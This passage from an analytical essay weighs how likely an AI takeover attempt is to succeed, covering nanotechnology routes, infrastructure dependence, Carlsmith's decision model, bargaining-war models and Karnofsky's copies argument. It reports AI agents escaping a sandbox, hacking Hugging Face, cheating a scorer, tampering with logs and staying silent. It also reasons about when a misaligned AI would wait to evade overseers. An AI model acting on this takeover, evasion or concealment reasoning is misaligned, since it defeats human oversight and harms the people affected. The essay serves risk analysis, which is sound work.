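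Soares answers that unlimited hacking, nanotechnology, biotechnology, direct hacking of human minds and unknown tricks of physics are easily enough for the argument to succeed. That is probably true of an AI that has them all. But Carlsmith was asking how strong the argument is without them, which Soares's answer doesn't address. In the AI Security Institute's tests, some models could take over small, undefended networks, which is far less than unlimited hacking.

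Experts disagree in a similar way about whether AI could let one country overpower all the others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first country with sufficiently advanced AI could cheaply neutralise every opponent's defences. Its supporters expect AI to invent new weapons and defences and to automate important industries. They also think AI could help overcome shortages of chips or energy that slowed AI research, for instance by designing better chips. Supporters of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work but not to produce military technology that lets one side prevail over all the others.

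Even if the dominance doctrine is right about countries, an AI that starts with only a bank account would have to do much more to achieve dominance, because a country already has factories, laboratories and soldiers.

### Nanotechnology as a test case

Yudkowsky has used nanotechnology for many years to illustrate how a superintelligence could turn thought into power. One reader quotes an early version in the comments on titotal's *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). In that version, the superintelligence skips earning money. It works out how to predict protein structures, designs its own proteins and has commercial laboratories make them. It uses the proteins to build a crude molecular factory, then uses that factory to build better ones, until it can arrange atoms more or less as it likes. Yudkowsky presents this as a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence might find a better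 method but this one would already be enough.

The part about protein structures has held up. The AI system AlphaFold predicts them so well that two of its creators shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold learned from a large set of structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

Predicting a protein's shape is also easier than designing one that does a particular job. Soares imagines a model trained to reduce its average error over all the atoms in an enzyme. The training would focus mostly on atoms in the middle, but whether the enzyme works may depend on a few atoms where it binds to another molecule. He argues that a successful designer has to concentrate on the intended result. The example suggests why AlphaFold's success did not immediately lead to molecular factories.

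titotal, who works on simulations of very small structures, looked into the later stages of Yudkowsky's story. These rely on "diamondoid" materials, which are stiff and strong like diamond. The idea is to hold atoms in a tiny tool and push them into place one after another. A group called the Nanofactory Collaboration began to research this in the early 2000s and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

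In one paper, the group simulated a basic step in which the tool puts a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and lets go. At that scale the tool can't grip the atoms by friction, so it has to bond to them and then break the bond at the right moment. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing a hand to each one. In the simulations, the atoms tended to come away with the tool. Placement failed four times out of five with a germanium tip and every time with a silicon one.

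A later paper reported that the germanium tip worked every time in a more advanced simulation. titotal found this surprising, but a reader with some knowledge of the method suggested that the earlier calculation might have neglected the energy of vibrating atoms. The simulations gave conflicting results on whether a single step would work, and a nanofactory would need a huge number of steps.

Only one experimental team joined the project, and its leader, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, described its work to titotal. After ten months, the team had only a few poor images of the diamond surface. Diamond is so hard that it damaged the microscope's tip, and the researchers had to move the tip to a metal sample to repair it, then move it back. Without clear images, they could not tell whether they had put an atom in the right place. They then turned to silicon, where they used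 mechanical force to operate a molecular switch.

titotal concludes that the calculations about the best tool for diamond were useless for building a nanofactory, at least until somebody finds a better way to see the surface. At the current rate of research, he guesses that such machines are at least 60 years away, if they are possible at all. Supporters have been far too optimistic before. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010.

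This is good evidence that diamondoid machines are much harder to build than their supporters expected. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because the field was small and poorly funded, and sixty years at its pace might not amount to much work.

### What remains if one route fails

Yudkowsky replied beneath the article that he now mostly talks about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" makes people worry about how to build diamond in particular. Many materials have covalent bonds, the strong links that hold a molecule's atoms together. A commenter called Muireall had already pointed out a drawback of giving up diamondoid, whose main attraction is that it is stiff enough for every movement to be precise. Machines made of softer materials would be more like living cells, where each step succeeds only some of the time and much of the machinery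 exists to fix failures.

bhauth (2023), in *Grey goo is unlikely*, lists physical obstacles to tiny machines that copy themselves and outperform all life. For example, 3D printers work by melting material, but large differences in temperature cannot last over very small distances. Machines that need a rare material would also run out of it. Even algae and bacteria often grow slowly for lack of iron. However, one of titotal's readers objects that an AI wouldn't need to outperform all life, because engineered organisms could be dangerous enough.

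titotal's readers argued about whether the failure of one route should change anyone's mind about takeover. One compared it to a warning that a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. If an engineer shows that the boilers are fine and the person giving the warning starts talking about a sandbar instead, listeners should become at least a little less worried. Another replied that the real prediction was sabotage, and that the boilers were only an example of how a saboteur might do it.

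How much the failure matters depends on how many other routes there are. Suppose an AI has ten possible routes to power, each with an independent 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 89%, and it falls only to 87% if one route is impossible. With two routes, it would fall from 36% to 20%. People also tend to choose their most convincing example, so its failure should count for more than the failure of a route picked at random. But Carlsmith's difficulty with the remaining stories suggests that nobody has shown there are many good routes.

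### A million superintelligences

Kokotajlo objected that titotal should have asked whether a million superintelligences could build a powerful nanofactory within a few years. His rough guess was a 50% chance that they could, but only about 5% for a nanofactory made of diamondoid. He thought that if they needed ten years or more, they would probably have better ways to take over.

| | Kokotajlo | titotal |
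|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose diamondoid nanofactory is physically possible | About 80% | 0–10% |
| Something self-replicating and better than existing life is possible in some material | About 95%, and dramatically better | Above 95%, but perhaps only slightly better |
| The main bottleneck | Experimental data or computing power | Experiments |
| A million superintelligences could build something powerful within a few years | About 50% | Probably not |

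Kokotajlo admitted that he had more or less made up his 50%, and said that titotal was doing the same with his own numbers. Kokotajlo argues that nobody knows how many experiments or calculations the problem needs. The number could fall anywhere in a huge range, and a million superintelligences could do far more of both than people have done so far. This is a sensible way to reason about an unknown quantity, and it makes a confident "never" and a confident "yes" equally hard to defend.

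titotal saw a dilemma for an AI that works in secret. If it relies on people in laboratories, the work goes at human speed. If it wants an automated laboratory, people have to build that first, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo replied that people would only be carrying out the AIs' instructions, so the work need not go at a human pace. He thought that building the laboratory might take less than a year, or a couple of years at most.

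But he assumed that the AIs had "an obedient human nation of servants", and he granted that working in secret would be significantly harder. In the takeover argument, nanotechnology is supposed to explain how an AI with almost nothing could gain power. An AI that already commands a nation has gained most of that power by other means. It would also have to keep its plans secret, and titotal pointed out that somebody in that nation might warn the rest of the world.

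### What calculation can replace

Whether thinking can replace experiments depends on what people or AIs have already measured and on how cheaply they can check an answer.

| Problem | What computation can do | What still needs the outside world |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw in a program | Find the flaw and test it, given a copy of the program | How the defenders have set up their own machines |
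| Predicting a protein's shape | Predict it well, using shapes already measured | Whether the protein does its job among thousands of other molecules |
| Placing atoms with a tool | Compare many designs and reject bad ones | Whether a promising step works, and whether anyone can see the result |
| Finding out what went wrong in an experiment | Suggest likely causes | Which cause is the real one |

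titotal explains that the equations of quantum physics are too hard to solve exactly for most materials. Researchers use approximations, and these take much more computing power as the structures get larger. A good simulation can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer. One reader replied that weeks or months are not long for a patient AI.

A simple model separates two ways in which intelligence could speed up a physical project. Suppose the project needs n experiments, one after another. Each takes a time e to carry out, and the researchers then think for a time h before the next one. If an AI thinks k times as fast as people, the project takes

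n × (e + h/k)

Suppose a project needs 50 experiments, one after another. Each takes two weeks to run, and a human team needs six weeks of thinking for each one. The team would finish in 400 weeks, or nearly eight years. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster would need about 103 weeks. Thinking a million times faster would save only about three more weeks, because the experiments themselves take 100 weeks.

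But a cleverer AI might also choose better experiments. If it needed only 10 instead of 50, it would finish in about 21 weeks. Nobody knows how far intelligence can reduce the number of experiments needed, and the claim that cognition is the bottleneck largely depends on this. The number can fall close to zero only where existing data already contain the answer.

### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discusses the same question in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about the possible benefits of AI. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

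Economists ask how much more an additional worker or machine would produce. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from extra pilots. Amodei thinks people should likewise ask how much extra intelligence helps with a given task. He lists five things that can limit its value, and the last column applies them to a takeover.

| Limit | Amodei's example | Effect on a takeover attempt |
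|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and experiments often have to follow one another | New physical technology takes time, however fast the AI thinks |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them | The AI may need facts that are secret or that nobody has measured |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict the motion of three bodies under gravity very far ahead | Chaos limits long plans, though the AI can adjust them along the way |
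| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials have to follow the law, and people are slow to change their habits | The AI can break the law, but has to avoid being caught |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and chips can hold only so many transistors | The limits are the same for the AI and its opponents |

Amodei's discussion of human constraints is mainly about an AI that respects them. He says an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and that a misaligned one would return the discussion to risk. A misaligned AI could skip safety trials and ignore property rights, so it might do some things faster than his country of geniuses. But it could not openly order whatever equipment it wanted or ask governments for help, and the need to hide would slow it down.

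He also expects limits to weaken over time. Greater intelligence might make it possible to study in a dish what now requires live animals, or to build a better particle accelerator faster. In biology, he thinks a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive more than half of all progress, and that talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Scientists had known about the natural system behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took about 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. The same few researchers tend to make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or a long series of experiments.

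CRISPR is good evidence for Soares's view that the world contains tools nobody has thought to use, but weaker evidence that thinking is enough to make them usable. The scientists who saw what CRISPR could do still had to make it work in cells, and others have spent years making its edits more accurate.

Amodei's critics disagree about whether he underestimates or overestimates the obstacles to rapid progress. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) argues that human imperfections, institutions and laws will slow progress more than he thinks. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can confidently rule out ways to speed up or get around most of his bottlenecks. The reader is right that the bottlenecks may not be permanent, but an AI that expects its developers to replace it within months needs to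 get around them quickly, and Amodei himself thinks they matter most at the beginning.

The limits do not reassure him. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that he has "civilizational concerns" about the same level of AI.

### Hired hands

Soares's claim about services for sale is partly true already, since people buy laboratory work, computing and delivery online every day. An AI could buy them the same way, but the sellers would still work at their own pace. titotal lists the dull parts of experimental work, such as ordering and delivering parts, preparing samples and maintaining equipment. He also points out that no AI can yet tell that a careless colleague has been contaminating the samples.

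Instructions may also be a poor substitute for practical skill. In a randomised trial of 153 laboratory novices, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) found that AI help had no significant effect on the primary outcome. The trial used models from mid-2025, and a superintelligence could explain things much better or hire professionals. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that anyone with a good enough adviser can do laboratory work.

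Professionals would make fewer mistakes, but they would be more likely to understand what they were making. An AI could hide its purpose by splitting the work between many firms. It would then have to combine their results and, if the product failed, find the fault without being able to inspect the work. Splitting the work also makes each experiment take longer, which increases e in the model above.

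### What people hold at the start

When an AI makes its first attempt, people will probably still run most of the power plants, chip factories and armies, and be able to switch off computers. The philosopher Benjamin Levinstein, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, wanted more discussion of advantages that people might have other than intelligence. The most obvious is control of the physical world. He also raised the possibility that people would give AIs power voluntarily, in which case they would lose that advantage.

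In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) discuss the idea that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence. People could decline to build it. If they did build it, they could keep control of the energy and chips it needed, avoid automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons of mass destruction or shut it down. In one version of the argument, Blake Richards and his co-authors (2023) say that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would depend on people as people depend on plants for oxygen.

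Swoboda and colleagues think humanity's chances are not promising once a superintelligence exists. It could make money in financial markets, sway public opinion and break into military networks. It could also copy itself to many places, become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption, and threaten to do damage if anyone tried.

Their case relies heavily on Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, from which they infer that such a system would probably find ways to acquire resources without human help. But most of their examples involve things that people run, so they show more convincingly how an AI could use human infrastructure than how it could manage without it. An AI that made a fortune in the markets would still need banks to honour its deposits, and one that hacked a power grid would still need people to repair the turbines.

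They are more hopeful about stopping the AI before anyone builds it, but they see two difficulties. Developers would have to recognise that a system was about to become dangerous, which is hard because new abilities often appear unexpectedly. Competing developers would also have to agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined it.

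The need for infrastructure also varies a great deal with time. The periods in this table are rough estimates.

| What the AI needs | Who provides it at the start | How soon it would suffer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and cooling | Power companies and data-centre staff | Minutes to days, depending on backup supplies |
| Repairs and spare parts | Technicians and manufacturers | Weeks to months |
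| New chips | A few specialised factories and their many suppliers | Years |
| Physical protection | Police, armies and private guards | As soon as someone tried to switch it off |

If a tenth of its remaining chips failed every year and it could not replace them, an AI would still have 59% of them after five years (0.9⁵). People who controlled only the chip factories would therefore have little leverage over it in a short conflict. Controlling the electricity supply would give them leverage immediately, but people need electricity too. They could cut power to one building fairly easily if they knew the AI was in it. If its copies were in thousands of buildings, people might have to cut power to hospitals and waterworks to stop it, and might hesitate for too long.

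### Whether the AI would destroy or control infrastructure

Soares argues that an AI indifferent to humanity has more options than people trying to make the world safe, because it can use cruder and more destructive methods. This is true of an AI that can manage without human industry. But an AI that still needs people to run its power plants cannot use many of those methods, since a war or pandemic that killed the workers would also cut off its electricity.

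RAND's 2025 study of extinction risk from AI concluded that it would be extremely hard for an AI to cause human extinction, though it did not rule this out. Among other things, the AI would have to be able to keep operating without people to maintain its systems. But an AI could take over the world without causing extinction, leaving most people alive and at work.

Richards and his co-authors' comparison with plants supports this distinction. People need plants, so they are unlikely to destroy them all, but they still decide which ones grow on most farmland. An AI that needed people would likewise have a reason to keep them alive, but that need would not give them any say over the future. Human conquerors have often preferred to keep a society working, as Cortés did at first in Tenochtitlan.

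An AI might do the same through a government or a few large companies. Engineers would keep the power stations running because their families needed electricity, and many might not know whose orders they were following. The AI would have to keep persuading, deceiving or threatening the people who give the orders until it could manage without them, but it would not need nanotechnology.

That could take years, and people could discover and stop it at any point. If they had, for illustration, a 1% chance of doing so each month, the AI would have about a 55% chance of lasting five years (0.99⁶⁰). If it needed only one year, its chance would be about 89%. How long it needed would depend partly on what people had already built. The AI would not need people to run any power station or factory that a company had already automated for commercial reasons.

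## How capable an AI would be when it made its attempt

An AI that depends on people for electricity and repairs gains from every power station and factory that people automate, so its odds usually improve if it waits. According to the patience premise, it would wait until it could win. If that is right, nearly all attempts would come from systems strong enough to succeed. But if AIs often try too soon, most attempts could fail even though a superintelligence would almost certainly win.

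### Which systems try

The success conditional is an average over the AIs that actually make attempts. The numbers in this table are only for illustration.

| Level of the AI | Chance that its attempt succeeds | Share of attempts if AIs are patient | Share of attempts if AIs are impatient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near human level | 2% | 10% | 60% |
| Well above human level | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| Overwhelming | 98% | 70% | 15% |
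| Average chance of success | | 77% | 26% |

The AIs are equally strong at each level in both cases, but patience triples the average.

An average of 26% is reassuring only if people use the early failures to prevent later attempts. If one AI at each level made an attempt, the weakest first, and people changed nothing after a failure, the chance that at least one attempt succeeded would be about 99% (1 − 0.98 × 0.6 × 0.02).

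An AI that cares only about taking over should wait if its chance of surviving until it is stronger, multiplied by its chance of success then, exceeds its chance of success now. For the near-human AI in the table, waiting to reach the next level is the better choice if its chance of surviving that long is above 5% (0.02 / 0.40). For an AI already well above human level, that chance must be above about 41% (0.40 / 0.98). A well-informed AI would therefore hardly ever make a hopeless attempt, but it might well make one with a 40% chance of success. Developers often replace a model within a year or so, and an AI that expects to be replaced has little reason to wait unless its successor will share its goals.

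AIs may also misjudge their own strength, and the ones that overrate their chances are the most likely to try. If 10,000 near-human AIs are running and one in a thousand wrongly believes it can win, ten will try. If one overwhelmingly capable system also tries, the average chance of success across all eleven attempts is about 11%.

### What an AI has to gain and lose

Carlsmith analyses when a takeover attempt would be rational from the AI's point of view. The AI must be able to make plans and stick to them, and must consider takeover an option. It must also care about results in the world over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and be useful. An AI that only wants to deliver a coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a plan that takes a year.

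Even then, five things affect its decision: its chance of success (p), how much it would value the world after a successful takeover (W), how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way (C), how it would fare after a failed attempt (F), and how good its best alternative to takeover is (B). Carlsmith gives no equation, but roughly, the AI tries if

p(W − C) + (1 − p)F > B

He thinks the classic arguments, such as Bostrom's and much of Yudkowsky's, rely heavily on assuming that an AI could take over very easily and in many ways. If p is almost 1, F hardly matters. If there are many routes, the AI can choose one that involves nothing it dislikes, so C is close to zero. The AI then tries whenever W is greater than B, even if it only very slightly prefers being in charge.

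Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has succeeded. Suppose the AI is already 99.9% sure that it has made a paperclip. If a takeover attempt carried a 1% chance that people would shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip, the AI would do better not to try.

When takeover is harder, the consequences of failure matter a great deal. In the next table, the AI values a successful takeover at 100 and its best alternative at 50, and it doesn't object to anything it would have to do to take over.

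| Outcome of a failed attempt, for the AI | F | Chance of success it needs before it tries |
|---|---|---|
| Far worse than not trying | −100 | Above 75% |
| Considerably worse | 0 | Above 50% |
| Slightly worse | 40 | Above 17% |
| No worse | 50 | Any chance at all |

An AI that has nothing to lose, perhaps because its developers will delete it whether or not it tries to take over, will try even when it is very unlikely to succeed. An AI with a lot to lose will wait until its odds are good, so its attempt would be more likely to succeed.

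Training an AI against particular kinds of behaviour is also more useful when it has few routes to takeover. An AI that could take over only by lying to people or breaking into data centres might never try if it had a strong enough aversion to both. If it had hundreds of routes, it might find one that its aversions did not cover, such as misleading people without saying anything it counted as a lie. Carlsmith thinks even fairly imprecise training might sometimes be enough when there are few routes.

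None of this helps against an AI that can take over easily, a prospect Carlsmith finds extremely scary. But he thinks weaker AIs matter too, partly because people could use them to improve computer security and alignment research before stronger ones arrive. The stronger AIs would then face better-prepared opponents.

### War between near equals

Weaker AIs might also fight because the two sides can't agree on a peaceful settlement. Goldstein (2025) examines this possibility in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. He assumes that the AIs have goals that conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. He leaves out much stronger AIs because a conflict with them would be as one-sided as people stepping on anthills.

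Goldstein starts from a standard model in which two sides divide a pot of resources worth 1. War destroys a fraction d of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. A side with a chance p of winning therefore expects p(1 − d) from war. If each side has a 50% chance and war destroys 20% of the pot, each expects 0.4, so both would prefer an equal split. Because war always destroys something, some deal is better for both sides, as long as they agree about the odds and trust each other to keep the deal.

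The AI and humanity may disagree about the odds. If war would destroy 20% of what they are dividing, and each believes it has an 80% chance of winning, then each expects war to yield 64% of the original total. No division can give both of them that much. With the same 20% loss, no deal is possible whenever their two estimates add up to more than 125%.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreements. AIs and humanity have never fought a war, and nobody knows how to convert a score on a test of AI ability into a chance of victory. Each side might bluff about its strength. Some people might refuse to believe that an AI could disobey, and so put their own chance of winning at 100%.

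Humanity and an AI might not trust each other to keep a deal, because AIs are likely to become stronger. Suppose the two sides divide a pot worth 1 in each of two rounds, a war destroys a fifth of each pot, and humanity's chance of winning falls from 80% in the first round to 20% in the second. If humanity fights at once, it expects 0.64 in each round, or 1.28 in total, because the winner keeps what is left of both pots. If it makes peace, the AI can offer it as little as 0.16 in the second round. Even if the AI gave up the whole pot in the first round, humanity would get only 1.16, so it does better to attack immediately.

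An AI that expects an attack may strike first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* describes a similar game in which people either trust an AI or try to shut it down, while the AI either cooperates or fights. Peace and mutual attack can both be stable, depending on what each side expects the other to do. Human suspicion could therefore provoke a takeover attempt before the AI was ready. This distrust would also make some compromises hard to reach. For example, an AI that accepted an off switch would give up some of the power it needed to enforce the rest of the deal.

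Wars like these would begin when the odds were fairly even, so they would lower the probability that a takeover attempt succeeds. Not all of them would be takeover attempts, since AIs might fight only for legal rights or a territory of their own. Such wars could happen only if AIs and humanity remained similarly powerful for some time. Goldstein thinks human-level power covers a wide range of abilities, but if AIs passed through that range in a few weeks, there would be little time to bargain or prepare for war.

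His model partly supports the patience premise, because a side that is growing stronger usually gains by waiting. That describes AIs as a group, but it may not describe a particular AI, since newer ones could soon overtake it.

A war between AIs and humanity might also be hard to limit. Goldstein points out that countries often limit their wars by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the rule against using nuclear weapons. AIs might have no cities or civilians, so the two sides would find it harder to settle on limits that protected both.

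### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together.

He imagines a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. Training it takes far more computing power than running it, so its developer could use the same computers to run a huge number of copies. If training takes T operations and each copy needs r operations per second, the computing power used for training could run

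T / (r × 31.5 million)

copies for a year, because a year has about 31.5 million seconds. With figures chosen for illustration, 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ per second for each copy, that is about 320 million copies.

Karnofsky estimates, based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, that there could be several hundred million copies of the AI. That is over a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could also work out how to run more copies on each one. Karnofsky thinks there could soon be billions.

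The estimate depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. If each needed a thousand times as much, the same computers could run only about 320,000 copies, as many as a very large company has employees but too few to rival humanity.

In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs mostly behave well until they can act together, as people often do before a revolution. Scattered incidents occur, but people keep using AI because it is profitable. If the AIs revealed their plans too early, people could attack the data centres where most of them ran, so the AIs would first need somewhere safer to run, such as servers and buildings that human allies had rented for them.

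If Karnofsky is right, being able to do more total intellectual work than their opponents might be enough for AIs to satisfy the first premise, even if no single AI thinks much better than those opponents. The gap between the two sides depends on how many of the AIs rebel. Suppose that AIs do 60% of the world's intellectual work and people do 40%. If half of the AIs stayed loyal, the rebels would have 30% of the total and their opponents 70%. If all of the AIs rebelled, they would have 60%. Karnofsky therefore thinks that dividing AIs among many companies and governments would not protect people if the AIs were willing to cooperate with one another.

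Large numbers also make a secret harder to keep. If each of a million copies had an independent one-in-a-million chance of giving the plan away, the plan would stay secret about 37% of the time. But copies of one model might behave alike, and so all keep the secret or all make the same mistake. If millions of near-human AIs act together, Karnofsky's argument is a good reason to give them more than the 2% chance in the first table, but it doesn't show that they would almost certainly win.

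### Whether there would be a warning

If weak AIs try to take over and fail, people get a warning shot. Soares expects few large ones. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that there is only a narrow range of ability in which an AI could do a trillion dollars of damage but couldn't kill everyone. He also expects abilities to jump as thinking improves, so he thinks developers might spend a long time taking AI from the level of a rat to that of a monkey, then pass the dangerous threshold in a weekend.

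How long AIs spend in that range depends on how fast they improve. Suppose an AI has to become 16 times as capable to get through it. If capability doubles every five months, this takes 20 months, and people might see several failed attempts in that time. If the AI can double its own capability every week, getting through the range takes four weeks.

Carlsmith has some sympathy for Soares's view, but he expects developers to spend years working with systems capable enough to teach them about the real danger. He doubts there will be one moment when someone presses a button and hopes for the best. Developers usually release a system in limited settings first, and they can restrict it again if something goes wrong.

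Soares also thinks that people would waste a warning. The coronavirus pandemic cost about $10 trillion, but he did not expect governments to respond by banning gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. AI companies have much more money and influence than the few academics who do that work. Carlsmith finds the example fairly compelling, but replies that the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did far less damage than the pandemic and still caused a strong reaction.

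Everybody knew a reactor had caused the Chernobyl disaster, whereas scientists still disagree about where the coronavirus came from. People might respond more strongly to an AI attack if it was clear that an AI was responsible.

Carlsmith imagines an AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon before people stop it by turning off the internet. He thinks this could lead to worldwide research bans, and even countries threatening to bomb one another's large computing clusters. Soares agrees that such an attack might be enough to change people's minds, but he doesn't expect it to happen, because the AI would need to be capable of that much damage and still be weak enough to lose.

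### The Hugging Face incident

There have already been smaller warnings. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, a May 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents tried to hide what they had done.

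The most serious known case was the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, so it had disabled some safeguards. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got out of their test environment, used login details they found online and exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

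METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how AI agents behaved at OpenAI, where three outside researchers spent a total of six days. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with its logs.

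This was not a takeover attempt. In Carlsmith's sense, an AI attempts takeover only if it chooses a plan partly because it expects the plan to lead to takeover, and these agents were trying to get a better score. OpenAI calls their actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, objects even to calling the models "rogue". She attributes their behavior to faulty rewards in a task people had given them.

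Faulty rewards may well explain the agents' behaviour, but Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, and that most carried on. One refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", but continued to use the access it had gained. This resembles the aversions in Carlsmith's framework, which can rule out some actions and leave others open.

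OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes difficult tasks without a safe exit in its discussion of the causes. In the formula above, B is low for an agent with an impossible task and no acceptable way to give up, so the agent has less to lose by breaking the rules.

The agents had no decisive advantage over anyone, and Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. The incident shows that AIs can do serious unauthorised harm long before they are strong enough to take over the world, and that people can get smaller warnings from much weaker systems. It doesn't refute Soares, because the damage was far less than a trillion dollars.

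Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that one of the company's teams noticed by late May that models had reached the internet. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says the agents hacked for two months without anyone realising. Both accounts could be partly right if the team noticed one escape but did not see how much else was going on. The company's failure to act fits Soares's low opinion of how people respond to warnings.

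The response after the attack was stronger. OpenAI promised stricter limits on network access and better monitoring, and some members of Congress have backed bills that would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which another of the investigators wrote for Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last.

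The agents' silence gives some support to Karnofsky. Axios reports that only a handful of the 1,200 considered telling OpenAI what was happening, and none did. If each had had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that all would stay silent would have been less than one in 100,000. So either the agents were extremely unlikely to report one another or their decisions were closely linked. But they were all working on the same test, which gave them a reason to cooperate. AIs with different goals might be more willing to report one another, particularly for planning a takeover.

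The incident is weak evidence about how many AIs are patient, because impatient ones are easier to catch. Suppose that 50 of 100 misaligned AIs are patient, and that overseers catch 80% of the impatient ones but only 2% of the patient ones. The overseers would catch 40 impatient AIs and one patient one, and might conclude that patient AIs are very rare.

OpenAI says that the safeguards it uses in its products would have flagged the attack. A more patient AI would try to avoid doing anything they could flag until it was ready. Overseers would then have to find its plans in its reasoning or messages, which may be difficult even when they have the records. METR used AI models to help analyse what the Hugging Face agents had written. Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the agents' reasoning often swayed these models, and he called the analysis "very credulous".

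## Published estimates of the chance of success

The chance that an attempted takeover would succeed can't be calculated from evidence, because nobody knows how many AIs of each strength would attempt one. The closest published figures are for the fifth premise in Carlsmith's 2021 report, which says that some of the AIs' power-seeking "will scale (in aggregate) to the point of permanently disempowering ~all of humanity". Carlsmith gave this a probability of 40%, and his reviewers' answers ranged from far below 1% to 95%.

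### Carlsmith's six figures

Each figure in the table is conditional on the earlier premises.

| Premise | Probability | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful planning AI systems are possible and affordable | 65% | AI progress may be too slow |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of specialised systems might do the same work |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | Training strongly against visible power-seeking might go a long way |
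| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures would probably come first, and people might respond |
| 5. The power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | A trillion dollars of damage is far less than the loss of all human control |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AIs might create a good future |

The six figures multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith says his estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and that low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10%.

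### What the fifth figure measures

The fifth premise assumes that the fourth has come true, so AIs have already caused about six times as much damage as Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith thinks the situation would look dire, but that people might still recover, for example by recalling products, passing laws or banning some systems worldwide. He points out that countries have held back from human cloning.

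Because the premise is about AIs in aggregate, his 40% is compatible with very different chances of success for a single takeover attempt. Ten independent attempts, each with about a 5% chance of success, would produce a total of 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). But if AIs attempted a takeover in only 40% of the cases that meet the fourth premise, and otherwise just stole money or seized some infrastructure, every attempt would have to succeed to reach the same total.

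A takeover would itself do more than $1 trillion of damage, so the fourth premise includes cases where the first serious failure is the takeover itself, as well as cases where people get a warning first.

### The reviewers' answers

Carlsmith collected twelve reviews in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Most date from 2021, but he added Eli Lifland's in October 2022 and Benjamin Levinstein's in July 2023. The third column of the table shows the product of each person's figures for the fourth and fifth premises.

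| Person | Fifth premise | Fourth and fifth together | Main reason or objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 95% | 86% | There may be no useful warning, and people would respond badly |
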